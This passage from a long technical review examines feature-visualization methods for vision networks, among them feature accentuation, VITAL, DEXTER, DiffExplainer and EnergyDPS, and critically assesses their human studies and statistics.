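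It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the exaggeration. The unaltered target was already a good natural exemplar, since it was among the 1,000 most activating crops. Hamblin and colleagues do not specify in their written description whether the other two groups saw it as well. If they did, the result is more impressive, because the photograph group would have had two real images to compare and still have done worse, and the score of the group with no explanation would show that the target alone did not help. If they did not, some or all of the benefit may have come from the target itself. Adding a group that saw only the unaltered target would show how much the exaggeration contributed.

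### Would the gain carry over to other units?

The paper's table gives each accuracy with a standard error of about 5 points, which makes the statistics puzzling at first. If the errors were independent, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$ points, and a gap of 2.5 points would be far from significant (p ≈ .72). The following explanation is an inference from the published figures; the researchers do not report it.

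The p-value makes sense if it reflects variation between participants. Someone who answers 50 questions with a 57% chance of getting each one right has a score with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 points. The average of 98 such scores has a standard error of $7/\sqrt{98} \approx 0.7$ points, and the difference between two groups has one of about 1.0. A gap of 2.5 points then gives p ≈ .013, which is close to the reported .021. Working backwards from .021 gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points between participants, a very ordinary figure for a test of this length.

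The standard errors in the table can't describe variation between participants. For the average of 98 participants to have a standard error of 5 points, individual scores would need a standard deviation of $5 \times \sqrt{98} \approx 49$ points, so about half the participants would have to get everything right and the other half everything wrong. A standard error of 5 points across the 50 units corresponds to a standard deviation of $5 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 35$ points, which is believable. It would mean that participants nearly always got some units right and nearly always got others wrong.

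The figure may also be the typical uncertainty for a single unit, since the percentage of correct answers has a standard error of about 5 points when 98 people answer one two-way question. In that case, the table does not show how much the units differ.

The p-value appears to bear only on whether another group of people would also do better with accentuation on these same 50 questions, and they probably would. A researcher would rather know whether accentuation would help with other units, and that depends on how much its benefit varies from unit to unit.

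Both groups answered questions about the same units, so comparing them unit by unit would be more precise than the 7.1 points above suggest. An easy unit is likely to be easy for both groups, so differences in difficulty would tend to cancel out. But a 2.5-point average gain across 50 units would be significant only if the gains for individual units had a standard deviation below about 9 points. Chance differences between two groups of about 98 people would already account for 5 to 7 of those points, so the true benefit would have to be nearly the same for every unit. That seems unlikely, and the limited evidence on individual channels from the 2020 experiment doesn't suggest a uniform effect either.

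The experiment also used only one question per unit, with one target and one pair of query images, so a good score for a unit may just mean that its pair was easy. This is less of a problem in the 2020 and 2021 experiments, where different participants saw different query images for the same unit. Repeating the experiment with several questions per unit, and allowing the benefit to vary between units in the analysis, would give a much better estimate of what accentuation adds.

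### Later work on brains

As of 2026, no study appears to have tested again whether accentuated images help people predict a unit's activation. The latest version of *Feature Accentuation* is a preprint from June 2024, apparently without a later journal or conference version. Neuroscientists, however, have used the method to study how brains respond to images.

Researchers first build a model of the brain area or neuron they want to study. They show photographs to a person or an animal and record the responses. They then run the same photographs through an image-recognition network and look for a weighted sum of its activations that predicts the responses. The weights define a direction in a layer of the network, and feature accentuation can treat this direction like a unit.

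*Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation* (Prince, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied feature accentuation using brain scans of people. Accentuating a photograph of several people in a room towards a brain area that responds to faces exaggerated the faces and hardly changed the background. When the researchers accentuated the same photograph towards an area that responds to places, the people disappeared and the walls became more prominent. They also reversed the sign of the activation term to make images that should suppress an area. Images made from 50 photographs for one person raised and lowered the responses that a model predicted for another person, but the researchers had not yet shown the altered images to anyone in a scanner.

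The next experiment tested the predictions on two macaques. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from areas of the monkeys' visual cortex that respond to faces. They built one model from an ordinary ResNet-50 and another from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Both models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. For each model, the researchers then altered ten photographs in eleven steps, from images that should reduce a neuron's firing to images that should increase it, and showed the altered images to the monkey the next day.

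With images from the adversarially trained network, the firing followed the intended steps closely, with an average correlation of 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second. With images from the ordinary network, the correlations were only 0.470 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network's images emphasized the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's images emphasized textures such as hair and fur.

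Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extended the experiment to five macaques and ten networks, including vision transformers. Most networks predicted the neurons' responses to photographs about equally well, but their accentuated images looked very different. Images from adversarially trained networks again controlled the neurons best.

Accentuation reveals differences between networks that perform equally well on photographs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand a network. Natural exemplars might not have shown that one model relied on contours and the other on fur, since photographs of faces usually contain both. However, these experiments measured how well an image drives a monkey's neurons, not whether a person who sees the image can predict anything.

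Accentuation can produce unnatural changes even though it starts from a photograph. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models that failed to control neurons tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns, and it offers a mathematical explanation. A model's prediction for a photograph with features $x$ is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. If a feature hardly varies between photographs, a wrong weight for it barely affects the predictions, so fitting the model does little to correct it. But accentuation moves the image in the direction of $w$, so the wrong weight affects how the image changes.

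Suppose a neuron responds to a coarse feature, which varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 10, but does not respond to a fine one, which varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that wrongly gives both features a weight of 1 still predicts the neuron's responses to photographs with a correlation above 0.9999. But when the optimizer follows the model's weights, it raises both features equally, so the model predicts twice the increase that the neuron shows, and half of the change to the image is a fine pattern that does not affect the neuron.

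The weights of a unit inside a network are known rather than estimated, so an image that raises the calculated activation does raise the unit's actual activation. But the unit may be sensitive to patterns that rarely vary across photographs. An accentuated image containing such patterns would accurately show what the unit responds to, but would be of little use for predicting its response to another photograph. The penalty in feature accentuation limits how far the image can move from its seed, but doesn't restrict the changes to ways in which photographs differ from one another. Wang and colleagues propose adding such a restriction.

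## Visualizations matched to the network's response to real images

MACO and feature accentuation both look for an image that raises a unit's activation, within certain limits. In the 2025 paper *VITAL*, Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics introduced a method that takes photographs that represent a unit and builds a new image that produces similar activations in the layers before that unit, instead of maximizing the unit's activation.

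The older methods often fill a picture with copies of one pattern. This repetition produces high outputs almost everywhere in a channel, whereas a photograph usually produces them in only a few places. An image that must match the mix of high and low outputs from photographs can't repeat a pattern much more often than photographs do. The same requirement should also keep the image from activating the unit far more strongly than any photograph would, or through the unnatural pathways that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2023.

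### Sort-matching

VITAL compares how many of a channel's outputs are high, medium or low, regardless of where in the picture they occur. For example, a channel with only four positions might output (4, 5, 3, 6) for the image under construction. It responds everywhere, as it would to a repeated pattern. The same channel might output (0, 8, 0, 2) for one reference photograph and (6, 0, 2, 0) for another.

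1. Sort each photograph's outputs from lowest to highest, which gives (0, 0, 2, 8) and (0, 0, 2, 6).
2. Average the sorted lists to get (0, 0, 2, 7).
3. Rank the outputs for the image under construction. The third position is lowest, followed by the first, the second and the fourth.
4. Give each position the average with the same rank. The targets for the four positions are then (0, 2, 0, 7).
5. Average the squared differences between outputs and targets: $(4^2 + 3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2)/4 = 8.75$.

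The optimizer changes the pixels to reduce this number. Here it would weaken the pattern in three places and strengthen it slightly where it is already strongest, leaving one clear copy and one faint one. The computer repeats the ranking at every step.

Sorting before averaging matters because the two photographs have their strongest responses in different places. Averaging the unsorted responses position by position would give (3, 4, 1, 1), in which no response is strong.

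In general, let $z_i$ be the channel's output at position $i$ of $n$, let $\rho(i)$ be that output's rank, and let $\bar{s}_k$ be the $k$-th lowest output averaged over the reference photographs. The loss for one channel is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i - \bar{s}_{\rho(i)}\big)^2.$$

VITAL combines this loss across all channels in several layers, typically five. In ResNet50, matching only the early layers reproduced colours and textures, and matching deeper ones added shapes but also fine noise. The method also penalizes noisy pixels, shifts the image slightly at every step, and fades out unimportant areas with a transparency mask like MACO's.

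Sort-matching came from research on style transfer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used it in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization* because the common alternative, matching only the mean and spread of the outputs, loses too much information. For example, the outputs (0, 4, 4, 4) and (6, 2, 2, 2) both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, but the first could come from a repeated pattern and the second from a single clear one. Sort-matching distinguishes them because it gives a loss of 4 between the two sets.

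DeepInversion, one of the alternatives to VITAL, does match means and variances. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Dreaming to Distill* to produce substitute training images for people who have a trained network but not its data. It starts from noise and raises the score of a chosen category while keeping each channel's mean and variance close to the values the network stored during training. Only networks with a component called batch normalization store these values, so DeepInversion doesn't work on standard vision transformers. It also makes pictures only of output categories, not of units inside the network.

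### The reference photographs

For an output unit, VITAL uses 50 random training photographs from the unit's category. For a unit inside the network, it cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, at most one per photograph.

The picture depends heavily on the choice of reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other categories to the 50 for each output unit, the share of pictures that CLIP recognized fell from 67% to 47%. Photographs chosen without regard to category or activation produced incoherent pictures. The number of references matters less. With only five, CLIP still recognized 58% of the pictures.

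For output units, the standard version of the method doesn't use the unit's own weights. It selects photographs by the labels people gave them, and its loss compares activations only in the layers before the unit, so replacing the unit's weights with random numbers would leave the picture unchanged. The picture for a peacock unit shows what the earlier layers register in photographs of peacocks, but not which parts of this the unit uses. Units inside the network don't have this problem, because each unit's activations select its patches and a further step takes account of what the unit uses.

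### Weighting by relevance

Even the patches that activate a unit most can contain things that don't affect it. If a unit responds to birds' beaks, many of its patches may also show grass, and earlier channels that detect grass will be active. Plain sort-matching would then add grass to the visualization.

VITAL deals with this by multiplying each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit, dividing its activation among earlier activations according to how much each contributed. For example, a grass channel with an output of 8 and a relevance of 0 has a product of 0, while a beak channel with an output of 6 and a relevance of 0.5 has a product of 3. The grass channel therefore doesn't push the optimizer to add grass.

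The paper demonstrates this on a ResNet50 unit that detects ears. One earlier channel responded strongly to the ears in a photograph and another to the background, but only the ears had high relevance. The visualization contained less irrelevant material when it was made with relevance scores than without them.

Görgün and colleagues also tried relevance scores on output units. The picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, then showed little besides the cap and its colouring, because the unit apparently makes little use of the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people understand easily and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning, and they leave the scores out of the standard version for output units. That makes sense if the goal is a recognizable mushroom, but a researcher who wants to know what the network relies on would learn more from the cap alone.

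### Automatic scores and failures

The main comparison used five networks, with three pictures per network for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. This table gives the results for ResNet50 and one vision transformer, with FID calculated from ResNet50's activations for both. The recognition test used CLIP to choose the category whose name, in phrases such as "a photo of a peacock", best fitted the picture.

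| Score | Network visualized | VITAL | MACO | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly by the same network | ResNet50 | 99.9% | 29.4% | – |
| Classified correctly by the same network | ViT-L-32 | 89.6% | 24.9% | – |
| FID (lower is better) | ResNet50 | 59 | 361 | – |
| FID (lower is better) | ViT-L-32 | 174 | 281 | – |
| Recognized by CLIP | ResNet50 | 66.6% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
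| Recognized by CLIP | ViT-L-32 | 56.0% | 17.5% | 65.8% |

The first two scores favour VITAL by design. VITAL copies the activations that photographs of a category produce, so the network will naturally assign its pictures to that category, and FID measures how well activations match those of photographs. DeepInversion, which also matches activations, scored slightly better than VITAL on both for ResNet50, yet CLIP recognized only 30% of its pictures. CLIP recognition is the fairest of the three tests because CLIP was not used to make the pictures.

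CLIP recognized the pictures VITAL made for another vision transformer, ViT-L-16, slightly more often than it recognized real photographs (68% against 65%). The pictures are probably easy to recognize because they show each category in an unusually typical form, but that doesn't establish that they explain the unit.

MACO may also be capable of better results. In 2023, VGG16 recognized 90% of the MACO pictures that Fel and colleagues made for ResNetV2. In the VITAL comparison, ResNet50 correctly classified only 29% of the MACO pictures made for it. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough that different settings may partly explain it.

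For 90 units inside ResNet50, *VITAL* compares the activations from visualizations with those from the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. The score can be read as the chance that a random visualization activates the unit more than a random photograph from this set. It was 56% for VITAL, 26% for MACO and 31% for the 2017 method. The paper treats a higher score as better, but for a method that copies photographs, the natural target is near 50%. VITAL's pictures seem to activate units about as strongly as the best photographs do, unlike the far more extreme visualizations in Borowski and colleagues' experiment.

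The low scores of the other two methods are surprising, since both try to maximize the activation. The random crops may be one reason. The researchers ran the 2017 method with MACO's settings, so both methods optimized enlarged crops of the image, and the whole image may activate the unit less than the crops do.

VITAL's pictures are not photorealistic, and the researchers compare some of them to paintings by Édouard Manet. The method has trouble with complicated scenes, such as those for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner" in ResNet50. Its Persian cat and husky have unrealistic anatomy, and for ViT-L-32 the scorpion and the water snake are hardly visible. According to the conference slides for *VITAL*, the parts of a picture sometimes don't fit together, particularly for objects without a rigid shape.

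Görgün and colleagues attribute the missing local detail to the loss. This is probably because, as in the four-number example, sort-matching handles each channel separately and ignores positions, so an eye and a nose can both be present in the right amount but in the wrong arrangement. Deeper channels that respond to whole faces only partly prevent this. A viewer therefore can't conclude from a jumbled cat that the network ignores how a cat's parts are arranged.

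### Ratings and descriptions by 58 volunteers

The first human study was an online questionnaire in three parts:

- Participants saw the name of a category and rated how well each method's picture reflected it, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). There were ten categories.
- They saw image crops that strongly activate a unit inside the network and rated, on the same scale, how well VITAL's and MACO's pictures reflected them. There were ten units.
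- They saw a picture of an output unit with no name or photographs, and described it in a word or a short phrase. There were nine such questions, and each participant saw only one method's picture for a given category.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In both rating tasks, the researchers report roughly ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) for VITAL as for the other methods. For the descriptions, they used a language model to measure how close each one was in meaning to the category's name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. At the 5th percentile, similarity was almost 0.5 for VITAL and about 0.25 for the others.

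The second part, the only one about units inside the network, gives higher scores to pictures that resemble natural exemplars. VITAL builds its pictures from crops like these exemplars, while MACO never uses them. The result confirms that VITAL's pictures resemble exemplars more than MACO's do, which its loss function is designed to achieve, but it doesn't show that they help anyone understand a unit.

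The free descriptions are better evidence because nobody told the participants what to look for, so a picture that looked vaguely right only once people knew the answer would not have been enough. The difference was also large. However, this part covered only output units, whose meaning researchers already know, and the scoring rewarded people for naming the category. Someone shown an ordinary photograph of an espresso would probably have scored high by writing "espresso" or "coffee". The study did not include photographs, so it can't show how close VITAL comes to them.

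### The occlusion task with 42 people

The second study used the task that Zimmermann and colleagues designed in 2021 and Fel and colleagues adapted in 2023. It tested four output units and nine units inside ResNet50, all chosen at random. Participants also rated their confidence, with 3 as the highest rating.

*VITAL* gives the results as percentages. The counts in this table are inferred from them.

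| Units | Method | Correct | Likely count | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | VITAL | 100% | 42 of 42 | 2.81 |
| Output | DeepInversion | 100% | 42 of 42 | 2.62 |
| Output | MACO | 92.86% | 39 of 42 | 2.51 |
| Output | 2017 method | 90.48% | 38 of 42 | 2.45 |
| Inside the network | VITAL | 95.24% | 120 of 126 | 2.43 |
| Inside the network | MACO | 88.89% | 112 of 126 | 2.14 |
| Inside the network | 2017 method | 87.30% | 110 of 126 | 2.05 |

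The inference rests on the study's design, which used four methods, four units and four sets of questions for the output units. If each set paired every unit with a different method, each person answered one question per method, giving 42 answers for each method. The other units involved three methods, nine units and three sets. The same pairing would give three answers per person for each method, or 126 in total per method. All seven percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of these totals.

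VITAL had six errors on inner units and none on output units, which is very good if it reflects real skill, but its advantage over MACO is less certain. On output units, the two methods differ by three answers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ .24 for this difference if the answers are treated as independent. On inner units, they differ by eight answers (p ≈ .10). VITAL's lead over the 2017 method on inner units is ten answers (p ≈ .04 before correcting for multiple comparisons). Even these figures are probably too favourable to VITAL, because the answers came from the same 42 people and concerned only nine units. Görgün and colleagues write that the results confirm VITAL's superiority, but the counts only suggest it.

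Every method also scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for differences between them. In 2021, people shown visualizations of units inside InceptionV1 chose correctly only 67% of the time on the original version of the task. Here, even the 2017 method reached 87% on units inside ResNet50, so the questions were probably much easier.

The study did not test a group without references, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy came from the visualizations. In the pilot study for MACO, people who saw no references answered 83% of questions about output units correctly. If the same rate held here, a group without references would have got about 35 of 42 right, and MACO's pictures would have added about four correct answers and VITAL's about seven.

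The study also compared MACO with the 2017 method, which it had clearly beaten in 2023. This time MACO led by one answer on output units and two on the others. With scores this high, a real advantage could easily go undetected, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one. The two methods also had more in common than in 2023. Both used MACO's cropping and noise, and they differed mainly in whether the strength of each frequency was fixed. If cropping accounts for much of MACO's benefit, as Fel and colleagues' own tests with automatic scores suggest, the difference should be small.

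### What the picture adds to the photographs

Neither study included natural exemplars as a competing explanation. The omission matters more for VITAL than for MACO, because VITAL requires exemplars as input. Anyone who has used VITAL on a unit inside the network already has 50 patches that activate the unit strongly, and could look at nine of them instead.

The researchers favor the visualization partly because it leaves out what the unit ignores. A patch shows the beak and the grass, while the visualization should show only the beak. This is an advantage over unmarked patches, but the relevance scores determine what to leave out, and a program could display those scores directly as a heatmap on each patch. If the scores are wrong, both displays will mislead, though the heatmap still lets the viewer see the photograph and judge whether the marking is plausible.

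VITAL can also separate the concepts in a unit that responds to several unrelated things. For one channel in ResNet50, MACO produced a single confusing picture. VITAL grouped 1,000 patches into clusters and made a picture from each, and these showed a burrito and a dog's body. Another channel responds to mattresses and racing cars, and a third to submarines, lotion bottles and bulbuls, which are songbirds. The clustering step is similar to the one Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 to choose their starting images.

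Here too, the clustering separates the burritos from the dogs before VITAL generates any images, and a row of patches from each cluster would show the same separation. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead changes the network, splitting a mixed channel into several that each respond to one concept. Ordinary activation maximization can then visualize each new channel separately.

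The picture might still be useful as a summary. Nine patches differ in many ways, so a viewer has to work out what they share, which participants in the 2020 experiment found hard for some units. VITAL averages over 50 patches, which could make the common feature easier to see. In one example, the channels most relevant to ResNet50's "pineapple" category produced pictures of groups of fruit. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the network learned too much from how its training photographs were composed. A viewer can see the grouping quickly in a single picture, although the patches presumably show groups of fruit too.

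However, because VITAL averages over the reference photographs, sky that is common in them will also appear in its pictures unless the relevance scores remove it. The method therefore gives up some of the independence from photographs that made feature visualization attractive, in return for pictures that people can recognize.

No later study appears to have tested VITAL on people, either against natural exemplars or against a control group without references. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, lists VITAL under activation maximization, although VITAL does not maximize activations. The paper's study with human raters uses MACO to represent that family.

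## Visualizations made with trained image generators

MACO and *VITAL* make their pictures more natural by matching statistics measured on photographs. Another approach uses a second network, an image generator that has learned from photographs how to draw realistic images. The search no longer changes pixels directly. It changes what goes into the generator, and the unit's activation guides the changes. If $G(u)$ is the image that the generator draws from the input $u$, the goal is

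$$u^{*} = \arg\max_{u} f(G(u)).$$

The optimizer can fill the picture with noise that activates the unit only if the generator can produce such noise. But the generator also tends to add patterns of its own, which a viewer may mistake for something the unit responds to.

### Searching a generator's inputs

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that turns a list of activations back into an image. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations those photographs produce in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Each reconstruction had to match the original in pixels and in activations, and be classified as a photograph by a second network trained to distinguish generated images from photographs.

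To visualize a unit, the method optimizes the list $y$ to maximize $f(G(y)) - 0.005\,\lVert y \rVert$. It traces the gradient back from the unit through the image and the generator and adjusts only $y$. It also keeps every number in $y$ within a range typical of photographs.

The pictures for CaffeNet's output units look almost real. Those for GoogLeNet look worse, and those for ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's, look worse still. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognizable it was.

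### Searching for a prompt

More recent methods use diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. In many models, a text prompt steers the result.

In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) leave the diffusion model unchanged and search for a prompt. The model receives each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, so the optimizer can adjust these numbers until the images activate the unit strongly. The result, called a soft prompt, need not correspond to any real word. Each step of the search uses new random noise, since a prompt fitted to one noise pattern would work for only one image. A user can also put ordinary words such as "a texture of" in front of the soft prompt to find out which textures matter.

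For CaffeNet's "bee" unit, DiffExplainer drew flowers without bees, while the 2016 generator drew bees. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the network relies on flowers to recognize bees, and that the older generator may hide this because it can draw only images like its training photographs. Together, the pictures suggest that both flowers and bees can raise the unit's activation, so either picture alone would give an incomplete idea of the unit. Pennisi and colleagues also report that their search sometimes gets stuck, depending on where it starts.

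Some of the same researchers replaced soft prompts with real words in a method called DEXTER, which Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, describe as follows:

1. Write a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___".
2. Have BERT, a language model, fill in the blanks. A set of adjustable numbers placed before the sentence influences its choice of words.
3. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and run the resulting image through the network under study.
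4. Trace the gradient of the unit's activation all the way back to the adjustable numbers, change them, and return to step 2.

The gradient was too weak after such a long path, so the method also rewards BERT for choosing the words that have produced the best average activation so far. In one run for the category "patio", the chosen word went from "head" through "window", "house" and "courtyard" to "patio". After the search, a second language model reads captions of the images and writes a report on what the network seems to rely on.

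Words are easy to read, but they limit what the search can find. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) had already avoided part of this limitation by adjusting both the starting noise and the numeric form of the prompt, with a separate version of the prompt for each denoising step. The search starts from an object that a vision-language model found in the unit's natural exemplars. The method distinguished four units that all respond to water. Each unit responded strongly to the picture made for it and only weakly to those made for the other three.

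### EnergyDPS

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Guancheng Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnergyDPS, a method that guides the denoising steps directly, without prompts.

Its objective concerns a whole collection of images instead of a single best one. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images, which says how likely each image is, and let $q$ be the distribution from which the visualizations come. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far $q$ departs from $p$:

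$$D(q, p) = \sum_{x} q(x)\,\big(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big).$$

The sum runs over all possible images. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and large if $q$ often produces images that are rare in nature. EnergyDPS aims for the $q$ with the smallest divergence among those whose average activation is at least some target $m$. The solution multiplies the probability of every natural image by a factor that grows with its activation:

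$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher target requires a larger $\beta$. The researchers call this a soft constraint because it makes images with low activations less likely without ruling them out. A hard constraint would keep only images with activations above a cut-off.

Suppose 90% of natural images don't activate a unit at all, 9% activate it at 5, and 1% activate it at 10. With $\beta \approx 0.48$, an activation of 5 multiplies an image's probability by 11 and an activation of 10 multiplies it by 121, before division by $Z$.

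| Activation | Natural images | Soft constraint | Only images at 5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 29% | 0% |
| 5 | 9% | 32% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 39% | 10% |
| Average activation | 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| KL divergence from natural images | 0 | 1.51 | 2.30 |

Both constraints give the same average, but the soft one stays closer to natural images. Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds in general and point out that a hard cut-off tends to select images that barely pass it, like the 90% in the last column. This criticism is fair for photographs chosen at random from above a threshold, but the human experiments of 2020 and 2021 mostly used the photographs with the highest activations.

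The soft constraint's target applies to the average, so in this example 29% of the images don't activate the unit at all, and a viewer could be shown one of them. For their comparisons, the researchers avoided this problem by tuning the guidance until the activation was about as high as for the four most activating photographs.

To generate an image, EnergyDPS repeats the following steps:

1. The diffusion model looks at the current noisy image and estimates what the finished image will be.
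2. The network under study processes this estimate, and the computer works out how changing the noisy image would change the unit's activation.
3. The diffusion model removes some noise as usual.
4. The method shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

The method skips the shift if the activation exceeds a set limit, which prevents the extreme activations that older visualizations produced. The procedure only approximates the formula for $q$, because exact guidance would require knowing how the probabilities of noisy images change at every step, and this is generally impossible to calculate.

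### The criticism of prompts

Zhou and colleagues argue that a prompt is an information bottleneck. A unit inside a network may respond to a texture or a curve that no prompt describes well, and a method that can change only the prompt can then only approximate that feature. According to their theorem, the best prompt-based distribution departs further from natural images than the soft-constraint solution at the same target activation, unless a prompt can reproduce that solution exactly. The theorem doesn't determine how large the difference is in practice.

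Their experiments used DINOv3, a recent vision network, and directions found in one of its layers by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. For a direction that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is a large gap, but it concerns one direction, and DEXTER's own evaluation focused on output categories, which have names. DiffExplainer's soft prompts reached 16.5 on the same direction, but in the researchers' view, its pictures often showed something different from what the photographs and the other methods suggested.

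Their second criticism is that DiffExplainer's pictures may reveal more about an output category than about the hidden unit being studied. To test whether the unit responds to an object or to its background, DiffExplainer maximizes the unit's activation and the category's score together.

### The generator's contribution

The main objection to all of these methods is that a viewer can't tell which parts of a picture come from the unit and which from the generator. In *DEXTER*, for example, Carnemolla and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a face belonged to someone in their twenties or their fifties. The report on the older group noted that the images showed mostly youthful features and suggested that the network had learned society's preference for youth. But Stable Diffusion drew the faces, and it may tend to draw people who look young. The network only had to rate the faces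 as more like those of people in their fifties than those of people in their twenties.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection in 2016 by training new networks on altered photographs. Each network learned 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. For one network, the researchers cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged them at random. For another they swapped the colours, and for a third they blurred the photographs. The same generator as before, trained only on normal photographs, still produced pictures with cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details for the altered categories. The generator therefore doesn't impose intact objects or natural colours on every unit. But these alterations were drastic and affected every photograph in a category, so the test can't show whether, for example, the grass in a picture of a lawn mower comes from the unit or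 the generator.

Carnemolla and colleagues started DEXTER's search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the category "tiger". The network then assigned 77% of the generated images to the intended category, compared with 75% after a normal start. This is good evidence that the starting word matters little, but both searches used the same Stable Diffusion model, so any biases in the generator would appear in both.

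Researchers can run the finished picture through the network to check that it activates the unit. This catches failures like DEXTER's 1.4, but a high activation doesn't show which part of the picture is responsible. For example, Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a unit's activation and a description of a great white shark. Across four images, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the description rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly. Someone who saw only the last image might well conclude that the unit responds to sharks. The researchers added the shark on purpose, but a generator's biases could add something irrelevant in the same way, and checking the activation would not detect it.

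Soft constraints don't solve this problem either. They keep the picture from becoming extreme and unnatural by keeping it close to what the generator would produce anyway. With weak guidance, most of the picture comes from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that are important to the network. When they replaced their generator with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another hardly changed, but neither measures whether the pictures had become misleading.

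Changing one thing at a time is a better test of what activates a unit. Augustin and colleagues start from a real photograph and make two versions, one that raises a unit's activation and one that lowers it, while penalizing changes to the main object. For a unit that influences the category "fiddler crab", the first version had more sand and the second had none. Features that both versions share can't explain the difference in activation, so the viewer has much less to consider. The generator might still change something else along with the sand, such as the lighting.

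DEXTER includes a rougher test of the same kind. For 30 categories, the researchers took visual details listed as important in the written reports and added them to a plain prompt containing the category's name. The average share of images that the network classified correctly rose from 65% to 81%. For "rifle", however, adding people in dark clothing and sunglasses lowered the share from 85% to 68%, so the report for that category probably listed the wrong details.

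### Tests with people

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there was no rigorous way to measure whether people can interpret a picture, and they ran no human experiment. The later methods were tested in user studies, but in most of these studies participants gave ratings.

In the DiffExplainer study, 100 postgraduate students in computer science saw photographs with the parts that activate a unit highlighted. They rated how much a generated image resembled those parts, from 1 to 5. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, about the middle of the scale, compared with 2.40 for feature attack, an older method that changes pixels to raise a unit's activation. The difference was statistically significant.

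For DEXTER, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared generated images with highlighted photographs in a similar way. They chose what the two had in common from a list that included shape, colour, texture, context and "none". They chose "none" less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer. DEXTER's images tended to match the photographs in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's in shape, texture or colour. This fits DEXTER's use of real words, which specify an object more easily than an exact texture.

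Like the *VITAL* ratings, both studies used natural photographs as the standard rather than as a competing explanation. Workers in the DEXTER study also gave its written reports an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, but they knew in advance whether each network had been trained on biased data, so their ratings can't show whether a report would have led them to discover the bias.

Participants in DiG-IN's user study judged photographs altered so that a network would assign them to a different category. They did not judge DiG-IN's pictures of units. They preferred DiG-IN's altered photographs in 59.5% of cases and those of an earlier diffusion method in 18.1%. They called 76% of DiG-IN's versions realistic, compared with 40% for the earlier method. This is good evidence of realism, but it has little bearing on whether people understand a unit.

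EnergyDPS tests the most relevant units, 100 directions inside DINOv3, but has the fewest participants. Four people and two AI models saw four images of each direction at a time, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
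| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 |

All four people gave EnergyDPS the highest average, as did both AI models. The size of its advantage over MACO depends heavily on Person 3, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score. The gap averages 0.86 points across all four people but only 0.30 without that person. (The paper's summary table gives human averages of 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO, slightly different from the averages of these individual scores.)

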